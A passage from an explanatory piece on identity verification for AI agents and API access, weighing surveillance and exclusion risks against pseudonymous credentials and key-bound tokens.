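Stronger identification also creates records of what people do. If one company confirms an agent's identity to every service it visits, that company can see that the same person's agent contacted a clinic, a bank and a trade union. South and colleagues accept that this could become a single point of surveillance.

One option is to give each service a different pseudonym for the same person, so that services can't match their records. Another is a verifiable credential, a signed statement from which the holder can reveal only the necessary part. An agent might prove that it works for a licensed hospital without naming the doctor. Services can also check these credentials without asking a central company each time. But the software for them is less mature than the software for ordinary logins, and cancelling them on a large scale takes extra work.

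Inside an AI company, identifying engineers takes away little of their privacy because the employer already knows them and logs what they do with the weights. A delegation token may even reduce confusion about whether a person or an agent acted. The privacy objection is stronger at an endpoint, where a journalist may have good reasons to hide their sources from the provider and their choice of provider from everyone else. Identifying the account, but not each person who uses it, would be enough for most billing and for limiting the damage from a stolen key.

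Identity checks can exclude small developers. In 2025, OpenAI began to require organisations to verify themselves before using some of its advanced models through the API. Verification required a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. A start-up whose founder lacks such an ID can't solve the problem through better engineering. Trusted-access programmes may exclude even more people if they favour institutions with a lawyer and a security department.

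Key-bound tokens and workload identities don't require any of this. The software is free, a client can generate its own keys, and the provider can bind an account's tokens to those keys without knowing the owner's legal name. South and colleagues say that people who host their own agents can use their framework too. Adoption mainly takes engineering time, which a provider can reduce by handling the keys in its standard software library. Providers could therefore require key binding from everyone, reserve identity documents for the few capabilities whose misuse would do serious harm, and offer a route for independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them.
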